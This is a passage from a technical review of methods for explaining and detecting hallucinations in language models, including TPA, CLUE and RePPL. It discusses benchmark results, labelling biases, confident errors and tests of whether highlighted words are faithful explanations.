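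Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight small models, from GPT-2 (137 million parameters) to Qwen3 (1.7 billion). Their seven prompts were four unfinished stories, a question about a passage on the Cassini space probe, a question about what "it" refers to, and "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?" The Mars question comes closest to a hallucination test. Of the five models whose responses the paper discusses in its main text, only Llama 3.2 1B avoided a wrong answer. The researchers didn't test whether the scores distinguish wrong answers from right ones, and seven prompts would be too few for such a test.

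The Cassini prompt shows how the scores can help with debugging. It began with "Passage:", followed by a text and a question about the launch date. Llama 3.2 1B gave the correct year, 1997, but then added confused remarks about the sentence. The token "age" in "Passage" had a negative score, and the replacement weights favoured "entence", as in "Sentence". When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model gave a coherent answer. It gave the same answer when they replaced only "age" with "entence", which produced the non-word "Passentence". This tests a highlighted token directly, but on only one example.

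In a broader test, they replaced prompt tokens with other likely candidates and generated new responses. The responses varied more when the original token had a strongly positive or negative score. They also used six of the models to compare the method with five others on four measures of faithfulness, and report that it was better or nearly as good in most cases.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so scoring every token of a ten-token question exactly requires calculating the response's probability about 1.28 million times. The researchers suggest using only the most likely replacements, which would take much less computation, but they have not yet tested this.

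### TPA

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) designed *TPA* to detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages relevant to a question and a model answers from them. They count a response as hallucinated if it contains anything inconsistent with the retrieved text, which they assume is relevant and correct.

The method divides each answer token's probability among seven sources. It converts the hidden state into probabilities before and after each model component and treats the change in the token's probability as that component's contribution. These contributions add up exactly to the final probability.

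Suppose a model with a single layer writes "1997" with a probability of 0.80. The probability is 0.02 at the start, 0.32 after attention, 0.52 after the feed-forward network, and 0.80 after the final normalisation, a step that rescales the hidden state. Attention contributed 0.30, which TPA divides according to the attention weights. If these are 0.5 on the passage, 0.3 on the question, 0.15 on earlier answer tokens and 0.05 on the latest token, the result is:

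| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Initial embedding (the latest token's vector before any processing) | 0.020 |
| Retrieved passage | 0.150 |
| Question | 0.090 |
| Earlier answer tokens | 0.045 |
| Latest token | 0.015 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.200 |
| Final normalisation | 0.280 |
| Total | 0.800 |

The total is exact, but the division of attention's contribution among heads is approximate. When a layer has several heads, TPA splits the layer's contribution into shares that all have the same sign. If the layer as a whole made "1997" more likely, a head that made it less likely would still get some of the credit. TPA measures the final normalisation's contribution as the difference between converting the hidden state with and without that step. Because the model always uses the step, the difference may partly reflect how poorly the conversion works without it.

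A low contribution from the passage is normal for a word like "the" but suspicious for a name. TPA therefore averages the seven contributions separately for each of 18 parts of speech, such as nouns and numerals. This gives 126 numbers per answer, and a classifier trained on labelled answers uses them to predict whether the answer contains a hallucination.

The table shows AUROC on RAGTruth. NoVo, a detector that uses the size of selected attention heads' outputs, was the strongest competitor on this dataset. The paper has no EigenScore results for the last two models.

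| Answering model | EigenScore | NoVo | TPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.605 | 0.761 | 0.787 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.664 | 0.851 | 0.868 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 0.842 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3 8B | – | 0.792 | 0.824 |

Claude Opus 4.6 judged which of Qwen3's answers were hallucinated. Its verdicts had matched human labels for 82 per cent of 450 other answers, so some of the labels in the Qwen3 row are probably wrong. Lu and colleagues also used Dolly, a set of only 100 examples, but the Dolly AUROC figures are hard to trust because one competing method has a negative value, which is impossible for AUROC.

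Separating the parts of speech raised F1 on RAGTruth by about 2 to 5 percentage points compared with averaging over all tokens. Removing the final normalisation lowered F1 for Llama 3 8B by 5.8 per cent.

The classifier's most important features show that it treated a Llama 2 answer as more suspect when the passage contributed little to the answer's nouns. Other patterns differed even between models in the same family, so a developer can't carry them over from one model to another. For example, a large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals indicated hallucination in Llama 2 7B but a correct answer in Llama 2 13B.

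TPA's explanation is also coarser than a heatmap of the question. It can show that the passage contributed little to the nouns in an answer, but not which words of the passage or the question led to the error. TPA requires full access to the model, and computing the features took about 20 seconds per answer on an A100 graphics card. The researchers processed one token at a time to save memory, so a faster version should be possible.

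### CLUE

CLUE explains uncertainty in sentences instead of scores. Its input is a claim with two or more pieces of evidence, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* describes three stages:

1. Measure the uncertainty, as the entropy of the three possible verdicts.
2. Find related spans. CLUE picks the attention head in the final layer that matters most to the verdict, and groups tokens from different texts that have strong attention between them. Each group becomes a pair of spans, which GPT-4o labels as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
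3. Write the explanation. The model receives the three most important pairs, gives its verdict and explains how the pairs affect its confidence.

For example, given the claim that vitamin D prevents colds, CLUE might pair "fewer infections" in one study with "no effect" in another and label them as disagreeing. It would then generate an explanation that the model is uncertain because the studies conflict. A reader could then check which study is more reliable.

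A second version, CLUE with steering, also changes the model's attention while the model writes. It sharply reduces the weight on everything outside the chosen spans in 100 attention heads. The researchers selected the heads whose removal most changed the verdict's entropy. The spans are chosen for their importance to the verdict, so they may not be the ones that made the model uncertain.

### Testing whether the sentences are faithful

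Entropy-CCT, a version of the correlational counterfactual test, tests whether explanations are faithful. It inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, and measures how much the entropy of the verdict changes in either direction. It then checks whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention the word more often when it changed the entropy a lot than when it barely changed it.

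The score is the correlation between the size of the entropy change caused by an inserted word and whether the explanation mentions that word. It ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose four inserted words change the entropy by 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. If the explanations mention only the first two, the score is 0.95, and if they mention only the last two, it is −0.95.

The researchers used 600 claims from each of two datasets, HealthVer (health claims) and DRUID (claims closer to everyday fact-checking), with 12 insertions per claim. The baseline prompt asked the model to find the important spans itself and explain how they affected its confidence.

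| Dataset | Model | Baseline prompt | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | Qwen2.5 14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer | OLMo 2 13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer | Gemma 2 9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID | Qwen2.5 14B | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID | OLMo 2 13B | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID | Gemma 2 9B | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE improved on the baseline every time, but its scores are close to zero. The best, 0.102, means the entropy changes account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in which words the explanations mention. Four of the six scores with steering were significantly above zero at the 1 per cent level, but the test treats the 12 insertions into one claim as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

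The baseline did better in other settings. On HealthVer with three pieces of evidence instead of two, it scored 0.08 with Qwen, while CLUE with steering scored 0.13. With a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two pieces of evidence, the baseline scored 0.12, which is higher than any CLUE score in the table, but CLUE with steering scored 0.18 in the same setting. Much of CLUE's advantage may therefore depend on the model.

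A limitation of Entropy-CCT is that it credits an explanation only when the explanation names the inserted word. For example, if "allegedly" makes the model less certain and the explanation mentions doubts about the source without using that word, the test counts the explanation as a miss.

CLUE's explanations also omit many of the span pairs they are supposed to convey. For the three models in the table, the explanations mentioned on average at most 44 per cent of the pairs each model had received. The reasoning model's explanations mentioned 67 per cent with steering. In a manual check of 150 pairs, 35 contained an incomplete or vague span, such as "D" for "vitamin D". GPT-4o had labelled 21 pairs wrongly, and 13 of those errors appeared in the explanations.

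Twelve people ranked explanations for 40 claims, with one explanation from the baseline and one from each of CLUE's two versions. They ranked a CLUE explanation first for overall quality 68 per cent of the time. Random ranking would give 67 per cent, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE, but the paper presents the result as a clear preference. For helpfulness, the figure was 73 per cent, only a little better than chance. The later experiment by Warren and colleagues is a better test of whether such explanations help people.

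Sun, the paper's first author, also notes that CLUE looks for the causes of uncertainty only in the evidence, though a model's answer can also draw on what it learned in training. If the model is uncertain about a claim that contradicts its training, and uncertain for that reason, CLUE will still present three pairs of spans as the cause.

CLUE took 17.2 seconds per claim on an A100, about two seconds longer than the baseline prompt. Labelling with GPT-4o cost about $0.003 per claim. When an open model, Qwen2.5 14B, did the labelling instead, Qwen's score on DRUID fell from 0.102 to 0.076.

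### How the methods compare

Each of these methods explains one input at a time, unlike a search for word combinations that reproduce the same error across many prompts. Only TPA has been substantially tested on hallucinations.

| Method | What it explains | Access needed | Cost | Tested on hallucinations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for entropy | Entropy of a prediction | Predictions with some inputs missing | Doubles with each input, unless approximated | No |
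| Covariance of explanations | Variance between several networks | Several networks, usually with their internals | One ordinary explanation per network | No |
| Temperature Scope | Sharpness of the next-token distribution | Model weights, for gradients | One gradient computation per answer token | No |
| Probabilistic Attribution | Probability of a given response | Token probabilities for any chosen text | One calculation per vocabulary token, for each prompt token | Only one question with a false premise |
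| TPA | Probability of each answer token | Hidden states, attention weights and labelled answers | About 20 seconds per answer on an A100 | Yes, for answers based on retrieved text |
| CLUE | Entropy of a fact-checking verdict | Model internals and a model to label the spans | About 2 seconds more than a plain prompt on an A100 | No, only on fact-checking verdicts |

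## How reliable is the detection that the explanations accompany?

An explanation of a wrong flag is of little use because it directs the reader to words that don't need checking. Huang and colleagues compared RePPL's flags with seven untrained scores and three trained probes, a fuller test than most other explaining methods have had.

### RePPL's results

The tests used four question-answering datasets. The models had to answer TriviaQA (9,960 questions) and Natural Questions (3,610) from memory, while CoQA (7,983) and SQuAD (5,928) come with a passage to answer from. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B answered every question by greedy decoding, and each detector had to predict which answers were wrong.

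The paper reports a mean AUROC of 0.813 for RePPL over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, although the figures in its main table average 0.815. EigenScore came second with 0.795. Most of RePPL's lead comes from Llama, where the lead averaged about 0.04. The lead was only about 0.01 with the two Qwen models, and EigenScore did better on CoQA with Qwen2.5 14B (0.825 against 0.797).

Merging the four datasets raised RePPL's mean AUROC to 0.833. Merging adds pairs with a wrong answer from a hard dataset and a correct answer from an easy one, and these pairs are probably easier to rank.

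RePPL also came first on 46 of 60 measures, but these measures overlap heavily. They cover four metrics for each of three models on five question sets, and the fifth set combines the other four. A score that ranks answers well on one metric will usually do well on the others.

At the best threshold, RePPL classified about 75 per cent of the answers correctly. Finding that threshold requires the test labels, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do slightly worse. Suppose a detector catches 75 per cent of wrong answers and flags 25 per cent of correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 150 wrong answers and 200 correct ones. More than half of the heatmaps for flagged answers would explain a false alarm, and 50 wrong answers would get no flag.

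### How much the question's scores contribute

RePPL multiplies a score for the question (InnerPPL) by a score for the answer (OuterPPL). Huang and colleagues tested each score separately on Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows AUROC.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnerPPL alone | 0.832 | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| OuterPPL alone | 0.782 | 0.841 | 0.777 | 0.761 |
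| RePPL | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.781 |

Adding InnerPPL to OuterPPL raised AUROC by 0.053 on CoQA but only 0.005 on TriviaQA. InnerPPL detects errors fairly well by itself on TriviaQA, but OuterPPL already contains most of its signal. On CoQA, InnerPPL contains most of OuterPPL's signal instead, and adding OuterPPL to it raises AUROC by only 0.003. The passage supplied with CoQA's questions can't fully explain the larger gain there, because SQuAD also supplies a passage and gained just 0.020.

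On trivia questions, the heatmap's shading of the question looks like half of the explanation, but the flags would be almost as accurate without it. A developer can print InnerPPL and OuterPPL separately to see which made a particular score high.

The question's scores may matter more for other models. With Llama, RePPL reached 0.852 on CoQA and 0.860 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.666 and 0.782 for the ordinary average of negative log-probabilities. These gains also include the effect of OuterPPL's different divisor, so they don't isolate InnerPPL's effect.

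### Trained probes detect more errors

Huang and colleagues trained three probes on the hidden state at the last token. The first, SAPLMA, is a small neural network, and the second is a logistic regression. The third, the mass-mean probe, has weights equal to the average hidden state for wrong answers minus the average for correct ones. The table shows AUROC on the merged datasets.

| Method | Needs labelled answers? | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
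|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average negative log-probability | No | 0.739 | 0.806 | 0.780 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.739 | 0.745 | 0.693 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.782 | 0.825 | 0.816 |
| RePPL | No | 0.836 | 0.837 | 0.825 |
| Mass-mean probe | Yes | 0.775 | 0.759 | 0.663 |
| Logistic regression probe | Yes | 0.871 | 0.877 | 0.906 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.856 | 0.894 | 0.915 |

SAPLMA and the logistic regression beat RePPL with every model, by up to 0.09 with Qwen2.5 14B. Huang and colleagues reply that probes need a lot of training data and tuning. An untrained probe can't compare hallucination risks, for example to follow a model's progress during pretraining. They consider RePPL's explanations worth its lower accuracy.

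Probes need labelled training data, which is an obstacle when a developer has no questions with known answers. It is a smaller obstacle in these experiments. The probes' training set held about 110,000 answers, four times as many as the test set, but a program labelled them by comparing them with existing reference answers, so nobody had to mark them by hand. A trained probe also takes less compute to run.

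The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because their training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe did worse when the training and test data differed. Even so, RePPL scored slightly higher than both strong probes on Natural Questions with Llama (0.793, against 0.791 and 0.743).

A developer could use a probe to flag hallucinations and RePPL to colour the words. The flags would be more accurate, but the colours would no longer explain them, because the probe's decision doesn't depend on RePPL's scores.

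### Which answers count as hallucinations?

All of these figures depend on the labels. Huang and colleagues converted each answer and its reference answer into embeddings, vectors meant to represent meaning, and labeled the answer a hallucination if the similarity between the two was below 0.9.

Judging answers by their similarity to a reference can mislabel them. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris, the capital of France", the extra words can lower the similarity enough that the correct answer is labeled a hallucination. The instruction to avoid full sentences should make such wordy answers less common. A wrong date can also be very similar to the right one, and so be labeled correct.

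*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of labelling answers against human judgements of 450 answers. Labels based on embedding similarity depended heavily on the threshold. The best threshold varied with the task and the wordiness of the answers, and a poor one gave nearly every answer the same label. Labels from language-model judges agreed best with the human judgements.

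Changing the labels can also reverse the ranking of detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that many papers use for labelling. Three people checked 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and a judge model (GPT-4o mini) disagreed. They judged only 40 per cent of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74 per cent of those that the judge model marked. Both methods would probably do better on a random sample, which would contain fewer difficult cases.

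Janiak and colleagues then tested detectors with both kinds of labels on Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The table shows the mean AUROC over the three datasets.

| Answering model | Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average negative log-probability | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 |
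| Mistral 7B | Average negative log-probability | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Mistral 7B | Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Mistral 7B | EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 |

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9 per cent fall in AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584, for the average log-probability with Mistral on Natural Questions. That percentage is relative to the new value. The fall is 31.5 per cent relative to the original value, which is still a very large loss.

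EigenScore beat semantic entropy for both models with ROUGE-L labels, but the ranking reversed for both with the judge's labels. This matters for RePPL because EigenScore was its closest competitor and semantic entropy was well behind, so a test with a judge model might produce a different runner-up or a different winner. Janiak and colleagues didn't include RePPL, so its AUROC under such labels is unknown.

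Huang and colleagues repeated their tests with ROUGE-L labels, using a threshold of 0.5. On the merged data, RePPL still led EigenScore with Llama (0.828 against 0.792) and narrowly with Qwen2.5 7B (0.833 against 0.828), but EigenScore led with Qwen2.5 14B (0.814 against 0.807). This is a weak check on the original labels, because both labeling methods compare an answer's text with a short reference and so can both mark a correct but wordy answer as wrong.

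### How length can inflate a score

Random labelling mistakes add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't favor any detector. Santilli and colleagues prove that labelling mistakes can favor a detector when it shares a bias with the labels. Answer length is the most obvious source of such a bias, because many uncertainty scores and many labelling rules depend on it.

Suppose a detector scores answers only by length, giving longer answers higher hallucination scores. It ranks four answers: one short and correct, one long and correct, one short and wrong, and one long and wrong. With accurate labels, its AUROC is 0.5, counting ties as half. Now suppose the labelling rule wrongly marks the long correct answer as a hallucination, so only the short correct answer still counts as correct. The detector scores both long answers above it and the short wrong answer equal to it, so its AUROC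 rises to 2.5/3, or 0.83, even though the detector hasn't improved.

Santilli and colleagues found this effect in real data from four models and four datasets. Token and character counts were competitive with uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when the labels came from judge models.

Answer length can affect both RePPL's score and the label used to evaluate it. OuterPPL multiplies the ordinary average by the ratio of the greedy answer's length to the samples' average length. If the greedy answer has six tokens and the samples average three, OuterPPL is twice the ordinary average. A long answer is also less likely to resemble a one-word reference. A correct answer can therefore be both scored and labelled as a hallucination because it is long.

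The choice of divisor may also reflect this bias. Huang and colleagues adopted it after observing that greedy answers were shorter than the samples when the model was right. If they used the embedding rule to judge which answers were right, they would have counted some long correct answers as wrong, making the pattern look stronger than it is.

The divisor can't explain much of RePPL's performance, though, since it improved AUROC so little on Qwen2.5 7B. Length could also affect RePPL's score through InnerPPL, because differences in length between samples change how much attention the question receives. Determining how much either effect matters would require testing RePPL on labels that don't depend on length.

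### Long answers and other tasks

Length can also be a warning sign, since a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on RAGTruth, the collection of answers based on supplied text. Llama 2 13B hallucinated in 27 per cent of its shortest fifth of answers and in 85 per cent of its longest fifth. Counting tokens reached an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty scores in the study, the best of which uses attention weights and reached 0.69. But within each fifth, the token count was close to guessing, at 0.54 to 0.57.

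The study covered three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B) and four tasks: RAGTruth, short factual questions, long factual answers, and questions about things that don't exist, which the model should decline to answer. Most scores worked moderately or well on the short questions but were much closer to guessing on RAGTruth.

A detection method's rank on one task poorly predicted its rank on another. Agnimo and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The mean τ was 0.09 to 0.13 when they compared the same model across tasks. When they compared different models on the same task, it ranged from 0.30 for questions about nonexistent things to 0.71 for long factual answers.

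CCP was among the most consistent methods overall, but even its usefulness depended on the model. When Agnimo and colleagues compared RAGTruth answers of similar length, CCP remained informative for Mistral but fell to about chance or below for both Llama models.

The comparison didn't include RePPL, whose published results all come from questions with short answers. Its lead over EigenScore is therefore weak evidence that it would also lead on summaries or long reports, where readers most need help finding possible hallucinations.

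### Errors the model makes with confidence

Better labels and longer tests wouldn't solve the problem of confident hallucinations. Huang and colleagues list these hallucinations as a limitation, saying that RePPL mainly captures hallucinations based on uncertainty. RePPL can sometimes catch an answer with high token probabilities, as in their Perplexity example, but it has little to measure when the model repeats the same mistake in every sample.

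*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often extra answers all agree with a model's mistake. The researchers asked two models 100 TriviaQA questions and generated three extra answers to each question. All three extra answers agreed with the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

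Ten samples would expose some of these. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.8, three samples will all repeat it about half the time, but ten will all repeat it only 11 per cent of the time. Seventeen errors are also too few to estimate a rate reliably.

Agreement between samples reached an AUROC of 0.765 for one model and 0.790 for the other. Asking the models to state their confidence along with the answer did much better, at 0.956 and 0.937. The stated confidence doesn't provide a token-level explanation, however, and with so few errors the exact figures could easily change. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also moved the stated confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for 4 to 9 per cent of the answers.

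### When the right answer was available

A model can make a confident error even when it has the right answer. For each question, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probabilities the model gave to every first token that could start an accepted form of the correct answer. If the total was at least 0.2 and the answer was still wrong, they called the case a commitment failure.

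In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12, a total of about 0.5. But greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of a different answer, because it had a probability of 0.31.

Nine instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow instructions) each answered a total of 3,000 short questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Commitment failures made up 16 per cent of the hallucinations for the smallest Qwen model (0.8 billion parameters) and 41 per cent for the largest (72 billion). For Llama, the share rose from 16 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 47 per cent at 70 billion.

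These figures overstate how often the models "knew" the answer. In about 80 per cent of commitment failures, the model's first token fit the correct answer but a later one didn't, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that Adam Smith was among the model's candidate answers. Cases like "Mos", in which the first token couldn't begin the correct answer, are clearer, and they made up between 3 and 10 per cent of all hallucinations.

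The labels may also be unreliable, because Yeom and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it didn't contain any accepted name. A correct answer in an unlisted form could therefore start with the right token and still count as a commitment failure.

The trend in the clearer cases still makes errors harder to detect with uncertainty scores. The average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. In models without instruction tuning, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make larger models more confident, including when they are wrong.

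With a probability of 0.57, about four in ten samples would still begin with another token, which gives RePPL some variation to measure. In a heatmap, a first token with a probability of 0.31 gets a score of 1.17, and one with 0.57 gets 0.56. The wrong token would look half as suspicious in the larger model, but it would still stand out from a token with a probability near 1.

The heatmap also couldn't show that the correct answer was among the alternatives. A developer would need the list of competing tokens for that, as with CCP.

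### When the passage is wrong

Misleading context can produce much more confident errors. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, along with passages containing the answers. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the passages to include plausible false information. Three models (Fanar 9B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B) then answered each question 15 times each with no passage, the correct passage and the false passage.

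With the false passage, many questions had almost no correct answers among the 15. Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that a model had answered mostly correctly without a passage but mostly incorrectly with the false one. The models' uncertainty on these questions stayed low or fell when the false passage was added, although a sensible detector should report more uncertainty because the passage conflicts with what the model had learned.

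The uncertainty measure behind this result treats the raw scores of the leading tokens (the logits) as amounts of evidence, so larger logits mean less uncertainty. But adding 10 to every logit would lower the measured uncertainty without changing any token's probability. The comparison also used only the most confident tokens of each answer, which could miss uncertainty in the other tokens.

One of the paper's examples shows the same effect in probabilities. When asked who the president of the United States is, Qwen2.5 7B began its answer with "Joe". The logits imply a probability of about 0.98 for that token, counting only the five tokens the paper lists. When given a sentence saying that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model began with "Ol", at a probability above 0.9999.

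If the samples also repeat "Oliver Trump" in the same words, RePPL assigns no uncertainty to the false sentence, although that sentence caused the error. The same would happen in the London yoga studio example if the page were more persuasive. A developer looking for the darkest words in the passage would find none and might conclude that the passage was fine.

### Whether training solves the problem

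Probes can use information that doesn't appear in the output, and Zhou and colleagues found that they helped most on questions where a model is likely to have learned a popular mistake. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the average log-probability reached an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60, while the best probe for each model reached 0.73 to 0.79. On TriviaQA, the best probes were ahead by less than 0.04.

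Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, give a reason to doubt that this ability extends to new subjects. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, how much probability they would give to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a probe on the adapted model reached 0.73 on topics outside the training set.

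The researchers then compared this trained confidence with consistency, which measures how concentrated the probability is on a few options, whether or not they are correct. For a question with $M$ options and an entropy of $H$ over them, consistency is

$$1-\frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Suppose a model gives one wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three, including the correct one, 0.01. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A confidence score that follows consistency would rate the wrong answer as probably correct.

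For Qwen3.5 9B on unfamiliar medical topics, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence again tracked consistency.

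Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn how well they do on familiar kinds of questions, and otherwise rely on how settled their answer is. A false belief can be just as settled as a true one, so some errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model. Their evidence comes from small models that chose between options without reasoning first, and longer answers could reveal more. Still, their explanation helps account for why probes do so well when the training and test questions come from the same datasets.

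### What a confident error looks like in a heatmap

RePPL's ranking can fail badly when a model repeats a wrong answer with high confidence. Suppose the answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, and all ten samples are identical. OuterPPL is then 0.020 and InnerPPL is 0, so the product is 0.005 × 0.020, or 0.0001.

A correct answer might have two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, samples of the same average length, and an InnerPPL of 0.03. The product is then 0.035 × 0.164, or about 0.0057, which is more than fifty times the wrong answer's, so the correct answer looks more suspicious.

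In the heatmap of the wrong answer, the whole question would be blank and the answer almost blank. A correct answer that the model knows well would look the same. Pale words therefore show only that the model's probabilities and attention were stable, not that the words are correct.

### Larger and newer models

The largest model in RePPL's published tests is Qwen2.5 14B, which dates from 2024. On the merged data, RePPL's AUROC was 0.837 for the 7B model and 0.825 for the 14B model. From 7B to 14B, AUROC fell on CoQA and rose on SQuAD, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

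Other detection studies also rely mostly on small or older models. Agnimo and colleagues used models from the Llama 2 period because RAGTruth's human labels apply only to answers those models had written. Yax and colleagues included the newer Qwen3.5 9B, but no large models. Yeom and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, and their results suggest that OuterPPL's signal could weaken as instruction-tuned models grow. Testing this would require running RePPL on larger open models, with labels from people or a validated judge.

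## Do the highlighted input words cause the hallucination?

Even when RePPL correctly flags an answer, the words it highlights may have had nothing to do with the error. Huang and colleagues write that the token scores "figure out which input tokens trigger hallucination". If this causal claim is true, changing the most strongly highlighted words in a prompt should make the error less frequent, and changing the same number of weakly highlighted words should have less effect. A good AUROC doesn't establish this, because a score can predict errors without identifying their causes.

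### Testing an explanation by changing the input

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, which researchers can check by erasure. If the heatmap is faithful, erasing the highest-scoring tokens should change the model's output, and erasing the lowest-scoring ones should not. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, give formulas for two common measures, comprehensiveness ($C$) and sufficiency ($S$):

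$$C=\max\bigl(0,\;p(\hat y\mid X)-p(\hat y\mid X_{\setminus R})\bigr),\qquad S=1-\max\bigl(0,\;p(\hat y\mid X)-p(\hat y\mid R)\bigr)$$

Here $X$ is the full input, $R$ contains only the highlighted tokens, $X_{\setminus R}$ is the input without them, and $\hat y$ is the model's original output.

Suppose the model answers the question about the New York yoga studio with the London studio's opening time, 8:00, at a probability of 0.6, and a method highlights the opening hours on the London page. If deleting the hours lowers the probability of "8:00" to 0.1, comprehensiveness is 0.5. If keeping only the hours leaves the probability at 0.55, sufficiency is 0.95. Most of the probability therefore depended on the highlighted words, which were almost enough to produce it on their own.

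*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that testing an explanation requires changing the features it covers and then recomputing the quantity it explains. For RePPL, this means changing words in the prompt, rerunning the model and recalculating the uncertainty. Entropy-CCT meets this requirement by recomputing the entropy after each word is inserted, whereas the ablations for Jacobian Scopes measured only the probability of the correct word.

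A researcher looking for triggers also has to count how often the model still gives the wrong answer, because uncertainty can fall without the error going away. Even a change that removes both may not be a useful fix. If we replace "Marta Ellingsen" with "Albert Einstein" in the question about the violinist's birth, the model will probably become certain and correct. The name clearly affects the uncertainty, but asking about someone else doesn't answer the user's question.

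### Deleted words and random words

Deleting words can leave text unlike anything in the model's training data. Zhao and Aletras argue that a model is unlikely to process this text in the same way as the original, so the result may reveal little about the original answer. This problem is especially likely to affect uncertainty, since a garbled question can make a model uncertain no matter which words are missing.

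Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much it matters which way the text is altered. They tested attention and gradient explanations for seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on four English classification tasks. For each text, they kept the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random selections that preserved the model's prediction less well than the explanation's own selection did.

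In one example, a model judges "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" to be positive, and the explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words leaves "gorgeous seductive", which beats 92 per cent of the random selections. Replacing words instead gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which beats only 68 per cent, although the highlighted words are the same.

The table shows some of the win rates for attention, in per cent. Random highlights would get a win rate of 50.

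| Model | Task | Others deleted | Others replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | Whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | Whether a long film review is positive | 71.3 | 91.8 |

For Llama 3.2 on the sentence task, the same explanations look very good under deletion but worse than random under replacement. Switching the alteration changed whether attention passed the researchers' 55 per cent threshold in only 5 of 28 comparisons, but a developer who has run only one version of the test can't know whether the other would reverse the result.

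Comparing against random selections matters just as much, because removing almost any words from a text damages the prediction. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random tokens, and these failures would have been easy to miss without the comparison. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often gave high scores to function words at the start of a sentence. In a separate test on written reasoning steps, Basu and Chakraborty compared ordinary comprehensiveness with their own measure in 120 settings. The two measures disagreed in 53, and in 49 of those the explanation passed on ordinary comprehensiveness but did not clearly beat random selections.

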